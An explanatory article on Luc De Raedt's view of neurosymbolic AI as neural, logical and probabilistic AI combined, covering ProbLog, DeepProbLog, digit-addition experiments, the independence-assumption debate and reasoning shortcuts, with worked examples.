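# Luc De Raedt's talks on neurosymbolic AI as neural, logical and probabilistic AI combined

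## Logic, probability and learning: the tutorials with Kristian Kersting, 2004 to 2017

Luc De Raedt is a computer scientist who directs Leuven.AI, the artificial intelligence institute of KU Leuven in Belgium, and is a guest professor at Örebro University in Sweden. He works on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic knowledge and reasoning. The term covers many kinds of system, but De Raedt uses it for those whose symbolic part is a logic. Since 2019 he has argued in keynotes and tutorials that the combination also needs probability. The title of a 2022 book chapter from his group summarizes this thesis, *Neuro-Symbolic AI = Neural + Logical + Probabilistic AI* (Manhaeve, Marra and colleagues).

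Manhaeve and colleagues argue that it makes sense to combine logic, probability and neural networks because each pair has already been combined. Statistical relational AI (StarAI) combines logic with probability and learns such models from data, neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with logic, and researchers have also combined probability with neural networks. They expect that adding probability will make logic and neural networks easier to combine. Training a neural network involves making small adjustments to numbers, and probability gives a logical statement a number to adjust, such as 70%, which a statement that is simply true lacks.

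### What each part does well and badly

A neural network is a stack of mathematical functions that turns raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each thing the photograph might show. Training adjusts the numbers in these functions until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody has to work out by hand which features of the input matter, and this is the main reason networks do so well on images, sound and text. According to Manhaeve and colleagues, networks need large amounts of the right data, and an expert in the subject can neither understand nor correct the resulting model. They also wrote that networks reason badly and fail when a test question takes more steps than the training examples did. This criticism, made in 2022, is now dated, because language models can reason through far longer problems. De Raedt told Demers (2025), in *Interview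 with Luc De Raedt*, that language models write programs very well, which he had never expected to see in his lifetime.

A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives answers. Prolog is the classic language for writing one. Given the fact that there is an earthquake and the rule that an earthquake sets off the alarm, Prolog derives that the alarm goes off, and the steps it took serve as an explanation. Rules can contain variables, so a single rule such as "X calls if the alarm goes off and X hears it" covers Mary, John and any future neighbor. But an ordinary logic program can't express that something is probably true. It either contains a fact or doesn't, and one false fact can make every conclusion drawn from it wrong. The program also can't use a photograph until someone has turned it into statements.

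Probability models can take unreliable evidence into account and update their estimates as more comes in. The usual example is the Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects and a table of each variable's probabilities given its causes. Such a network is limited by its fixed list of variables, so one drawn for Mary and John doesn't cover Bob. Exact calculation is also intractable in general, because it is #P-complete, which places it among the hardest counting problems and makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

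De Raedt put it more bluntly to Demers, saying, "Logic is too limited, probability too, neural networks as well." He added that a combination has their weaknesses as well as their strengths.

### Where the thesis came from

In the same interview, De Raedt recalled that he started out in a logic group but wanted to do machine learning, so he combined the two. He added probability later, and neural networks later still, after a visitor arrived who was working on combining them with logic.

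De Raedt did much of his work in the middle stage with Kristian Kersting. In the early 2000s the two had developed Bayesian logic programs, a first attempt at writing Bayesian networks as rules with variables. *Probabilistic logic learning* (De Raedt and Kersting, 2003) surveyed research combining probabilistic reasoning, logical representation and machine learning. A 2004 tutorial with the same title at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, built on the survey.

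De Raedt and Kersting thought ordinary machine learning lacked relations. *Probabilistic ILP* (2005), the tutorial they gave at the European conference ECML/PKDD, contrasts the new work with older methods. (ILP stands for inductive logic programming, which means learning logic programs from examples.) Some of the older methods assumed that all examples have the same structure and are statistically independent, while others allowed relations but treated them as certain. Neither assumption suits web pages. A page's topic depends partly on the topics of the pages that link to it, so the pages are not independent, and a link is only uncertain evidence of the topic. By 2005 researchers had produced many formalisms for such cases, and *Probabilistic ILP* names ten and adds "and many more".

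Between the two tutorials came an invited lecture at ALT 2004, a conference on the theory of learning. De Raedt (2004), in *Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming*, called the integration of probability, first-order logic and learning "one of the central questions of artificial intelligence". He tried to bring order to the formalisms by asking what a training example looks like:

- In learning from entailment, an example is a single statement that the finished program should be able to derive, for instance that Mary called. This suits probabilistic grammars, where the statement is that a given sentence belongs to the language.
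- In learning from interpretations, an example is a full description of one situation, listing everything that was true in it. De Raedt called this the method of choice for Bayesian networks.
- In learning from proofs or traces, an example is a whole derivation, step by step. Markov models, which describe sequences of states, fit here.

De Raedt and Kersting (2004), in *Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming*, worked out the same scheme as a paper.

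De Raedt kept to the combination of logic, probability and learning for more than a decade. In the opening chapter of a 2008 book, De Raedt and Kersting (2008) presented statistical relational learning as the combination of the three. In 2016 they published a textbook with Sriraam Natarajan and David Poole, *Statistical Relational Artificial Intelligence*, subtitled *Logic, Probability, and Computation*. UBC's *CPSC 532*, the page for a course Poole taught at the University of British Columbia, recommends it for much of the basics. All four gave a tutorial of nearly the same name on 4 December 2017 at NIPS, the machine learning conference since renamed NeurIPS (NeurIPS, *Tutorials Hall C*). The abstract, NIPS's *Statistical Relational Artificial Intelligence*, lists the foundations of logic, of probability, of learning, "and their respective combinations", but does not mention neural networks.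 They are also absent from a talk De Raedt gave in London three months earlier, which used many slides marked with the same four names. In that talk, *Probabilistic Logic Programming and its Applications*, De Raedt (2017) said the key question in AI was how to combine reasoning with relational data, dealing with uncertainty, and learning.

In the tutorials with Kersting, De Raedt argued for combining logic, probability and learning. His later thesis put neural networks in place of learning, and it would be wrong to read that thesis back into the tutorials. Learning is something a model does, while a neural network is a kind of model, so the change is more than one of wording. StarAI systems learned probabilities and rules over statements that someone had already written down. Adding neural networks extended the programme to perception.

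De Raedt added neural networks in later tutorials with other co-presenters, which kept the older material as their first half. De Raedt, Dumancic and colleagues acknowledge on the title slide of *From Statistical Relational AI to Neural Symbolic Computation* that they reuse slides from tutorials with Kersting, Poole, Natarajan and Angelika Kimmig. For IRDTA's course *DeepLearn 2023 Winter* (2023), De Raedt wrote the relationship as an equation: "Neuro-Symbolic AI = StarAI + Neural Networks". The later systems keep the mathematics of StarAI almost unchanged.

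### ProbLog and the burglar alarm

De Raedt, Kimmig and Hannu Toivonen introduced ProbLog, a version of Prolog with probabilistic facts, in 2007. Its first application was finding connections in a network of uncertain information. Biomine, a biological database in Helsinki, is one such network. One of its links gives a probability of 0.22 that the gene presenilin 2 takes part in a certain cellular process. This number reflects the reliability of the source and the confidence assigned by the extraction software.

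The idea behind the language dates from the 1990s, when Poole and Taisuke Sato independently saw that a basic statement in logic and a random variable in probability theory can be the same thing. For example, "there is a burglary" is a statement that is true or false in logic, and a variable that is true with some probability in probability theory. Treating the two as one object turns an ordinary logic program into a probability model without adding new reasoning rules. De Raedt and colleagues present this as the interface between logic and probability.

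Their running example goes back to a 1988 textbook by Judea Pearl. A house has an alarm, which a burglary or an earthquake will set off, and neighbours who call if they hear it. In ProbLog:

```
0.1 :: burglary.
0.2 :: earthquake.
0.5 :: hears_alarm(mary).
0.4 :: hears_alarm(john).

alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
calls(X) :- alarm, hears_alarm(X).
```

The first four lines are probabilistic facts, each true with the stated probability and independent of the others. The last three are plain Prolog rules, where ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and".

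The program can be read as tossing one weighted coin for each probabilistic fact. The results, together with everything the rules derive from them, form a possible world, which assigns true or false to every basic statement. For example, if the coins give a burglary, no earthquake, Mary hearing the alarm and John not hearing it, the rules add that the alarm goes off and that Mary calls. The probability of this world is the product of the probabilities of the four coin results, 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024. Four coins give sixteen possible worlds, and their probabilities add up to 1.

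The probability of any statement q is then the total probability of the worlds in which q is true:

P(q) = sum, over all worlds where q is true, of (product of p for each true fact) × (product of 1 − p for each false fact)

Computer scientists call this calculation weighted model counting, because logicians use the word "model" for an assignment that makes a formula true, and here each model counts according to its weight. For the alarm, only the first two coins matter:

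| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | yes |
| no | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | no |

The three rows with an alarm add up to 0.28. Mary hears the alarm half the time, so she calls with probability 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14.

Prolog finds two proofs that the alarm goes off, one from the burglary with probability 0.1 and one from the earthquake with probability 0.2. The probability of the alarm is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28. The 0.02 is the probability that both events occur, and it is subtracted because both proofs hold in that case, so adding their probabilities counts it twice. Leaving out the subtraction causes only a small error here because the probabilities are small. With a burglary at 0.7 and an earthquake at 0.6, it would give the alarm a probability of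 1.3.

This is the disjoint sum problem, which causes much of the field's difficulty. One subtraction corrects the sum for two proofs, but the textbook correction for ten overlapping proofs has up to 1,023 terms. Listing the worlds is also impractical, since every extra fact doubles their number and thirty facts already make more than a billion.

ProbLog calculates the probability in four steps. It first collects the facts and rules that bear on the question, replacing variables with names. It then rewrites them as one logical formula: Mary calls exactly when she hears the alarm and there is a burglary or an earthquake. Next, it compiles the formula into an arithmetic circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications, and finally it evaluates the circuit. Compilation is the most important step because it splits the formula into cases that cannot be true together. In the circuit that De Raedt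 and colleagues show, one branch covers an earthquake that Mary hears about from the alarm (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). The other covers a burglary without an earthquake (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04). Because these cases exclude each other, this time it is correct to add their probabilities, which again gives 0.14. Compiling can still take a great deal of computation, and in bad cases the circuit becomes enormous. Once the circuit exists, though, evaluating it again with new probabilities takes little computation.

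The same method can calculate probabilities given evidence. If the alarm is sounding, the probability of a burglary rises from 10% to about 36%, because cases with a burglary account for 0.10 of the alarm's total probability of 0.28. If the radio then reports an earthquake, only the first and third rows of the table remain, and the probability of a burglary falls back to 0.02 / 0.20, or 10%. This drop follows from adding up the rows' probabilities, without any rule in the program that an earthquake makes a burglary a less likely explanation.

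Without any probabilistic facts, a ProbLog program is an ordinary Prolog program. ProbLog can also express any Bayesian network over true-or-false variables, by attaching probabilities to rules. Manhaeve and colleagues do this for a less reliable alarm, which goes off with probability 0.95 after a burglary, 0.29 after an earthquake alone and 0.001 when neither has happened. Unlike a Bayesian network, ProbLog can also describe individuals nobody has named yet. Another of the tutorials' examples predicts grades from how able a student is and how hard a course is. The same few rules cover any school. For 1,000 students and 100 courses, they produce 101,100 random variables (one per student, one per course and one per pair), with only a few probabilities to estimate.

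Learning, the third member of the older trio, can supply those probabilities in place of an expert. If someone has recorded everything that happened on many nights, the estimated probability of a burglary is the share of nights that had one. Usually the record has gaps. In the London talk, De Raedt explained the standard remedy, which is to replace the missing counts with expected ones, computed from the current model, and repeat. With the numbers above, a night when the alarm rang and nobody found out why would count as about 0.36 of a burglary. His group's ProbFOIL program also learns the rules, searching for the set that brings the predicted probabilities of the examples closest to the given ones.

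All of these methods need someone or something to supply the statements. ProbLog can reason about whether Mary heard the alarm, but it cannot learn to recognise an alarm in a sound recording or a burglar on camera. De Raedt and colleagues note that a StarAI program can contain a list of raw numbers but cannot learn from them as a neural network does. His group addressed this limit with DeepProbLog, in which a neural network can supply the probability of a fact.

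## Adding neural networks: the 2019 argument and the DeepProbLog example

DeepProbLog adds one construct to ProbLog, the neural predicate, which is a statement whose probability is the output of a neural network. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced the language. The same five researchers drew a general argument from it at a 2019 workshop. Their paper, *Neuro-Symbolic = Neural + Logical + Probabilistic* (De Raedt, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2019), sets out two requirements for neurosymbolic systems.

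### The two demands

The special-case requirement is that a combined system must still do everything each of its parts could do alone. De Raedt and colleagues argue that a framework combining A and B is not a true unification if it can't fully reconstruct A, because it has lost some of A's abilities. DeepProbLog meets the requirement by construction. A program without neural predicates is an ordinary ProbLog program, and ProbLog already has Prolog as a special case. Training a program that consists of a single neural predicate amounts to training the network in the usual way.

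The other demand is that models that learn from samples be able to handle uncertainty. De Raedt and colleagues conclude that neurosymbolic AI needs probability as well as logic. They give two reasons why adding probability makes it easier to combine neural networks with logic. First, it provides a clear training objective, which is to make the training examples as probable as possible. Second, training needs gradients, the rates at which a result changes as each number it depends on changes, and probabilities have them.

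The special-case requirement is most convincing when someone needs the logic after training. Many rival systems use rules only as a penalty, which adds to the training loss whenever the network's outputs break a rule. This makes violations rarer but still possible, and it leaves no logic program to query after training. However, someone who wants a classifier to give each picture exactly one label may not need the rest of Prolog, and a system that gives up exact logic can take less computation to run. Meeting the requirement also doesn't guarantee a real combination, since software that lets the user run either Prolog or a neural network has both as special cases without combining them. DeepProbLog does combine them, because it trains the network through the rules.

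The demand about uncertainty doesn't require probabilistic logic, because a system can handle uncertainty outside the logic. A neural classifier outputs probabilities, so a program could take the most probable answer and pass it to ordinary logic as a fact. Manhaeve and colleagues accept in their 2022 chapter that this may be enough when the network is confident, but a network still in training usually isn't. Some systems therefore pick an answer, change it if it contradicts the rules, and train the network on the corrected answer. Others use fuzzy logic, in which statements are true to a degree between 0 and 1.

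Fuzzy values have gradients too, so the argument from gradients doesn't favour probability over fuzzy logic. De Raedt later loosened the demand accordingly. *How to make logics neurosymbolic*, a set of slides by De Raedt, Marra and colleagues for a 2023 talk, adds the instruction to "interpret PROBABILITY broadly (including fuzzy)".

A better reason to prefer probability is that it preserves the meaning of the logic. Suppose statement b has the value 0.3. In probability, "b and b" also has the value 0.3, because it is true in the same possible worlds as b. A common version of fuzzy logic multiplies the values and gets 0.09, so repeating a condition in a rule changes the answer. Another version takes the smaller value, which correctly gives 0.3 for "b and b" but also gives 0.3 for "b and not b", which can never be true.

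### Digit addition

The talks usually explain DeepProbLog with digit addition. Each training example is a pair of images of handwritten digits, labelled only with their sum. A picture of a 3 and a picture of a 5, for instance, carry the label 8. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection for testing image recognition. The program has two lines:

```
nn(digit_net, [Image], D, [0,...,9]) :: digit(Image, D).
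addition(Image1, Image2, Sum) :- digit(Image1, D1), digit(Image2, D2), Sum is D1 + D2.
```

The first line declares the neural predicate. For any image, the network digit_net gives a probability to each digit D from 0 to 9, and these ten probabilities add up to 1. The second line defines addition in ordinary Prolog, so the network only has to recognise single digits.

Consider one training step, for a pair with the label 1. Suppose that the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1. For the second image it gives 0.2 to 0 and 0.6 to 1. The rest of the probability goes to larger digits, which can't be part of a sum of 1. Two readings remain, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, and they exclude each other:

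P(sum = 1) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50

Training should bring this number closer to 1. The gradients show how much each output of the network contributes:

| Output of the network | Value | Gradient of P(sum = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First image is 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| First image is 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Second image is 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second image is 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Each gradient is the probability of the digit needed in the other image. If the first image is a 0, for example, the second has to be a 1, which has probability 0.6. DeepProbLog finds the gradients with the same arithmetic circuit that computes the probability. Each node in the circuit holds a value and its gradients, and the gradients follow the usual calculus rules for sums and products.

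The system then passes the four numbers to the network, where standard training software works out how to adjust the internal weights. In symbols, for a training loss L and a weight θ:

dL/dθ = dL/dP × sum over outputs p of (dP/dp × dp/dθ)

The logic supplies dP/dp and the network supplies dp/dθ, so each derivative can be computed without the internal details of the other component. With the usual loss, L = −log P, the first factor, dL/dP, is −1/0.50 = −2.

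All four gradients are positive, but the network can't raise all four outputs because the probabilities for each image have to add up to 1. The reading 0 + 1 accounts for 0.48 of the total 0.50, or 96%. The step therefore pushes the first image's probability of being a 0 up from 0.8 towards 0.96, and its probability of being a 1 down from 0.1 towards 0.04. The network is learning from its current best guess about the pair, and other examples correct bad guesses. A sum of 0 can only come from two 0s and a sum of 18 only from two 9s, so those labels identify both images.

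### What the experiments found

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, compared the program with a plain neural network that mapped each pair of images directly to one of the 19 possible sums. With about 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog got 97.20% of test sums right and the plain network 93.46%. The gap was larger with less training data. The scores were 92.18% and 78.32% with 3,000 pairs, and 67.19% and 23.64% with 300, though DeepProbLog's results with 300 pairs varied widely between runs. DeepProbLog's network had to learn only ten digits, rather than the hundred combinations of digits that the plain network had to learn.

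The digit network also worked in a new program without further training, getting 93.36% of sums of two-digit numbers right. A plain network trained on 15,000 such sums got 60.85% right.

Another experiment tested the demand about uncertainty more directly. Manhaeve and colleagues replaced a share of the training labels with random numbers from 0 to 18 but left the test labels correct. They tried the plain network, the two-line program, and a longer program with a probabilistic fact called "noisy". In the longer program, the label is a random number if "noisy" is true and the sum of the digits if it is false. DeepProbLog learned the probability of "noisy" while learning to recognize the digits.

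| Share of random labels | Plain network | DeepProbLog | DeepProbLog with noise rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 93.46% | 97.20% | 96.64% |
| 60% | 52.67% | 92.90% | 94.12% |
| 80% | 8.79% | 46.42% | 73.22% |

The longer program estimated the share of random labels at 0.618 when it was really 0.6, and at 0.803 when it was 0.8.

These historical results, from a small task with clean images, are good evidence for giving a network a rule it would otherwise have to discover, but weaker evidence for the three-part thesis. At 60% noise, the two-line program already led the plain network by 40 percentage points, and the noise rule added only about one more. The noise rule made a large difference only at 80% noise. The comparison didn't include a fuzzy version of the same program, so it can't show that probability works better than fuzzy logic.

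A simplified poker game relies more heavily on probability. Each example showed each player's two cards and was labelled with the chance of a particular result, such as a loss. The players also shared one more card, which was usually hidden. DeepProbLog had to learn to recognise the cards and to estimate how often each kind came up as the hidden card. In six of ten runs it did both, estimating the frequency of queens, for example, at 0.396 when the true figure was 0.4. In the other four it mixed up the cards, in some cases swapping queens and aces.

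### The independence assumption

ProbLog treats its probabilistic facts as independent. DeepProbLog likewise treats its networks' outputs as independent given the images, except for the ten possible values of a single digit, which exclude one another. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) argues that this assumption makes models overconfident and harder to train.

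Their example is a traffic light that can't be red and green at once. Suppose that a camera image gives no clue which of the two lights is on. A sensible model would give each an even chance and rule out the combination. Independent outputs can't express this:

| Lights on | Sensible model | Independent outputs, 0.5 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red only | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Green only | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0 | 0.25 |
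| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

If the outputs are independent, the probability of obeying the rule is 1 − P(red) × P(green), which reaches 1 only if one of the two probabilities is 0. Training on the rule alone therefore pushes the model towards certainty that one particular light is off, even with no evidence about which one.

A natural answer is to condition on the rule, as ProbLog does when it computes the probability of a burglary given an alarm. If each light starts at 0.5, ruling out "both" leaves the other three cases at one third each, which expresses doubt reasonably. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that training doesn't stop at these values, because it maximises the probability of the rule before conditioning, which is only 0.75 when each light is at 0.5.

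They also prove that the solutions are often disconnected, with digit addition as one example. For a single pair of images with the label 1, the model can satisfy the label completely by settling on 0 + 1 or on 1 + 0, but not on a mixture of the two. A model that has settled on the wrong reading must therefore satisfy the label less well before it can reach the right one.

Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) rejected the criticism in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*. They work at Örebro University, where De Raedt is a guest professor, and they thank him for feedback. They objected mainly that van Krieken and colleagues had trained only on examples that obey the rule. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires built the traffic light in DeepProbLog, using an image of a 1 for a light that is on and a 0 for one that is off, and included examples that broke the rule. The model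 learned to recognise both lights, although no example had a label for an individual light. It could do this because only one combination breaks the rule, so every violation must consist of two images of a 1. When the researchers left the violations out, the model predicted "both off" for every input.

They also tried a single network that gave each of the four combinations its own probability, with no independence assumption. It did worse, converging on one permitted combination for all the permitted inputs.

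Their other objection is that DeepProbLog is a full programming language, in which extra facts can create any dependence the programmer wants. A short ProbLog program gives the even odds that independent lights can't:

```
0.5 :: coin.
red :- coin.
green :- \+ coin.
```

Here "\+" means "not", so exactly one light is on, each with probability 0.5. This answers the criticism as it applies to the language, but not as it applies to programs that lack the extra fact. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, concede the point about expressive power, but note that the standard benchmarks come with fixed programs that lack such facts. They also argue that the traffic light with violations was too easy a test, because its labels are enough to identify the digits.

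### Reasoning shortcuts

In their own test, van Krieken and colleagues used the exclusive-or of two digits, each of which is 0 or 1. The label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that mistakes every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0 still gets every label right. They trained a model with independent outputs 20 times. All 20 runs learned to predict the labels, but 11 had swapped the digits.

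This is a reasoning shortcut. The model gives the right answers and satisfies its rules, but the network has learned the wrong concepts. Formally, let the program β turn a list of concepts c into a label. A shortcut is a relabelling α that changes some of the concepts but satisfies β(α(c)) = β(c) for every c that occurs in the data. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) credits Emanuele Marconato and colleagues with first characterising the problem in 2023 and identifying four conditions under which it arises.

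De Raedt and colleagues expect two advantages from the combination that shortcuts can undermine. They want to reuse a trained network in other programs, but a network that has swapped 0 and 1 will fail in any program that needs the digits themselves. They also value logic because its proofs explain an answer, and here the proof would contain the wrong digits. The program's probabilities won't necessarily reveal the error, since the network can give the wrong digits probabilities close to 1.

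Digit addition is a favourable example in this respect. Two 3s carry the label 6, so a network that gives every 3 the same value must give it the value 3, and the same holds for the other digits. In their 2019 paper, Manhaeve and colleagues also tried replacing the written sum with a third image, which removes this constraint. The network soon classified every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 is valid arithmetic. They prevented this with a penalty for predicting the same digit too often, but only a strong penalty worked reliably.

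The most dependable remedy is to label some of the concepts directly. In another of their experiments, each image showed two coins and was labelled only with whether they had landed the same way up. Of 100 runs, 11 reached the intended solution, 33 reached a different one that fitted the labels equally well, and 56 reached none. When ten examples were added that also labelled one of the coins as heads or tails, 92% of runs reached the intended solution.

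Ten labels take little effort to provide, but larger tasks can need many more. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes networks built around prototypes, representative examples of each concept, and reports strong results with very few labels, even on a benchmark designed to provoke shortcuts. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that the network's internal representations of the inputs form clusters. *Constraint-Based Analysis* studies how to tell from the rules whether they permit shortcuts, and how much computation the check takes.

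When more labels aren't available, a model's probabilities can at least reflect the uncertainty. In 2024, Marconato and colleagues proposed combining several networks that have learned different readings. For the exclusive-or task, the correct reading and the swapped one should ideally get equal probability. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) derives this target from the symmetries of the problem, treating concepts that can't be distinguished using the data as equally likely.

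Van Krieken and colleagues showed in 2025 that a network can learn such doubt if it considers both images together and trains with a loss that favours spreading probability evenly over the valid readings. The network still predicted 99.73% of the exclusive-or labels correctly. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on the digits, was 6.6 percentage points, against 55 for independent outputs. On the traffic light task, where the labels do determine the digits, the same design got only 75.73% of the digits right, while independent outputs got 99.87%. A network that predicted the digits one after the other got 88.83% right on that task, and its calibration error on exclusive-or was about 10 points.

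## Classifying other systems and giving a general method: talks of 2020 to 2024

After the 2019 paper, De Raedt used the three-part thesis to sort other researchers' systems, and later to explain how to build new ones. He began sorting them in the tutorial with Dumančić, Manhaeve and Giuseppe Marra that reuses the older StarAI slides. Its main claim is that StarAI and neurosymbolic AI have similar problems, so solutions found in one should work in the other. The tutorial also aims to find unexplored combinations of features, according to its KU Leuven web page, *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*.

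In the tutorial, De Raedt and colleagues compare systems along seven dimensions:

1. whether the system reasons by finding proofs or by finding possible worlds that satisfy its rules
2. whether the model is directed or undirected
3. which type of logic it uses
4. whether it represents things as symbols or as lists of numbers
5. whether it learns only the numbers attached to its rules or also the rules themselves
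6. its semantics, meaning what those numbers stand for
7. how much of logic, probability and neural networks it preserves

The thesis depends mainly on direction, semantics and how much a system preserves. The list of dimensions is open to revision. *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2024) merged direction into the contrast between proofs and worlds, and added the kind of learning task as a new dimension.

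### Rules as a penalty and rules as a program

ProbLog is a directed model, because its rules lead from causes to effects like the arrows of a Bayesian network. StarAI's best-known undirected model is Markov logic, which gives each rule a weight. A world that breaks a rule becomes less probable but remains possible. The tutorial's example is the rule that Bob is happy if Anna and Bob are friends. Of the four possible worlds, only the one where they are friends and Bob is unhappy breaks the rule. The rule has a weight of 0.29, so that world counts 0.75 and the other three count 1 each. The rule therefore holds with probability 3 / 3.75, or 80%.

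Neurosymbolic systems divide in the same way. In one family, rules act as a penalty during training, much like the weighted rules of Markov logic. Semantic Loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an example. Suppose a network has separate outputs for "cat", "dog" and "bird", and the rule is that exactly one of them applies. If the outputs are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the rule holds with probability

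0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.504 + 0.054 + 0.014 = 0.572

The penalty is −log 0.572, or about 0.56. Training multiplies the penalty by a weight that the user chooses and adds it to the ordinary loss. The penalty doesn't depend on the right answer, so the network can also learn from unlabelled pictures. The sum is a weighted model count, which ProbLog also computes.

Logic Tensor Networks, by Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez, also penalise broken rules, but with fuzzy logic. Networks assign each statement a degree of truth, and the system combines these into a degree for each rule. Both methods use only the network after training. In their 2019 paper, De Raedt and colleagues cite Xu's own finding that networks trained with Semantic Loss don't consistently satisfy the rules. When the rules and the data conflict, the chosen weight determines which prevails.

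The other family keeps the logic as a runnable program. Neural theorem provers, which Tim Rocktäschel and Sebastian Riedel introduced in 2017, look for proofs as Prolog does, but also let different symbols match to a degree. They can then use a fact about a "grandfather" to answer a question about a "grandpa", with a score that depends on how close the two words' learned vectors are. De Raedt and colleagues object that this changes the logic so much that ordinary Prolog is no longer a special case. DeepProbLog leaves the logic unchanged, and a programmer who wants approximate matching can write it as an extra rule.

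Rules that still run after training can be changed without retraining the network, as Marra and colleagues point out. They can also correct the network's decisions. In the 2023 talk, given at KR, a conference on knowledge representation, De Raedt and colleagues showed this with a "shield" for a driving program. The network proposes to accelerate with probability 0.5, turn left with 0.3 and turn right with 0.2. Its sensors report an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield multiplies each proposal by its safety and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

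| Action | Network's proposal | Probability of safety | Product | After the shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.140 | 0.24 |
| Turn left | 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.276 | 0.48 |
| Turn right | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.28 |

The probability of staying safe was 0.576 under the original proposals. Under the new ones it is about 0.73, if the sensors' probabilities are right. A penalty during training might have made the network's proposals similarly safe, but nothing would then check its decisions on the road.

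The best evidence that solutions carry over from StarAI is a substitution the tutorial calls reparameterization. It takes a StarAI system and replaces some of its fixed numbers with the outputs of neural networks:

| StarAI system | What the numbers are | Neural counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProbLog | Probabilities of facts | DeepProbLog |
| Markov logic | Weights of rules | Relational Neural Machines |
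| Probabilistic Soft Logic | Degrees of truth | Logic Tensor Networks |

The parallel is weaker for neural theorem provers. StarAI systems treat two symbols as either the same or different, so they had no method for approximate matching that the provers could use.

### The 2019 table and Kautz's typology

The 2019 paper had already compared nine systems on three criteria: whether neural networks are a special case, whether logic is a special case, and whether the system is probabilistic. Only DeepProbLog, the authors' own system, met all three. Semantic Loss came closest, missing only the criterion on logic.

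This result is weak evidence of which system is best, because the criteria came from the paper's own position statement and DeepProbLog's design already satisfied them. A table with columns for speed, or for the ability to learn new rules, would have ranked the systems differently. The table does support the narrower claim that most systems of the time kept only part of the logic.

The same group's later survey is less favourable to DeepProbLog. Marra and colleagues graded 22 systems, using a capital L, P or N for a part that a system preserves in full and a small letter for one it preserves in part. No system got all three capitals. DeepProbLog and seven others got LpN. DeepProbLog got a small p because the survey's standard covers methods of calculation as well as what a system can express, and a logic program makes it harder to find the independent parts that speed up a probability calculation.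 The grades also involve judgement. For example, the survey's table grades TensorLog as LpN, but the text lists it among the systems that preserve logic fully and neural networks only in part.

Henry Kautz proposed a broader typology in a 2020 lecture at the AI conference AAAI. It has six types, which differ in how the neural and symbolic parts are connected:

- A network takes in symbols and produces symbols, as a language model does with words.
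- A symbolic program calls a network, as AlphaGo's search did to evaluate positions in Go.
- A network turns raw data into symbols and passes them to a symbolic reasoner.
- Symbolic rules supply the examples on which a network trains.
- Rules shape the network itself, as in Logic Tensor Networks.
- A network calls a symbolic reasoner, much as a language model can call a calculator.

Kautz's typology covers systems that De Raedt's leaves out. Language models that call calculators or run programs are now in everyday use, but they don't fit De Raedt's scheme, which requires the symbolic part to be a logic. Marra and colleagues state this restriction, and the KR slides include a warning that the talk may not cover the whole field.

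De Raedt's scheme makes finer distinctions among logical systems than Kautz's typology does. In Kautz's typology, DeepProbLog is closest to the type in which a network passes symbols to a reasoner. That description would also fit a program that takes the network's best guess and never corrects it. At KR, De Raedt and colleagues cited Kautz when they called for an "interface layer" between the network and the reasoner rather than a pipeline. In DeepProbLog the neural predicate is that interface, and training signals pass back through it to the network.

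### A method in seven steps

In a 2022 talk for ELLIIT, a Swedish research network, De Raedt and colleagues gave a four-step recipe for building a neurosymbolic system. The last step was "inference and learning", which they marked as the harder part. The KR talk broke this part down, making seven steps in all. A version of the burglar alarm from the 2024 survey, with a security camera and an earthquake sensor, can illustrate them:

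1. Choose a logic. Here it is Prolog, with the usual alarm rules.
2. Treat neural networks as predicates. One network judges from the camera image whether there is a burglary, and another judges from the sensor whether there is an earthquake.
3. Replace true and false with numbers, which can be probabilities or fuzzy degrees of truth.
4. Build the proof for the example. Mary calls if she hears the alarm and there is a burglary or an earthquake.
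5. Insert the networks. Their outputs become the numbers for "burglary" and "earthquake" in the proof.
6. Replace AND and OR with arithmetic.
7. Differentiate the result, so that training can adjust the networks.

The sixth step takes the most care. With probabilities, AND becomes multiplication, but OR can become addition only after compilation has removed the overlap between the two events. "A or B" becomes "A, or else not A and B", and its probability is

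p(A) + (1 − p(A)) × p(B)

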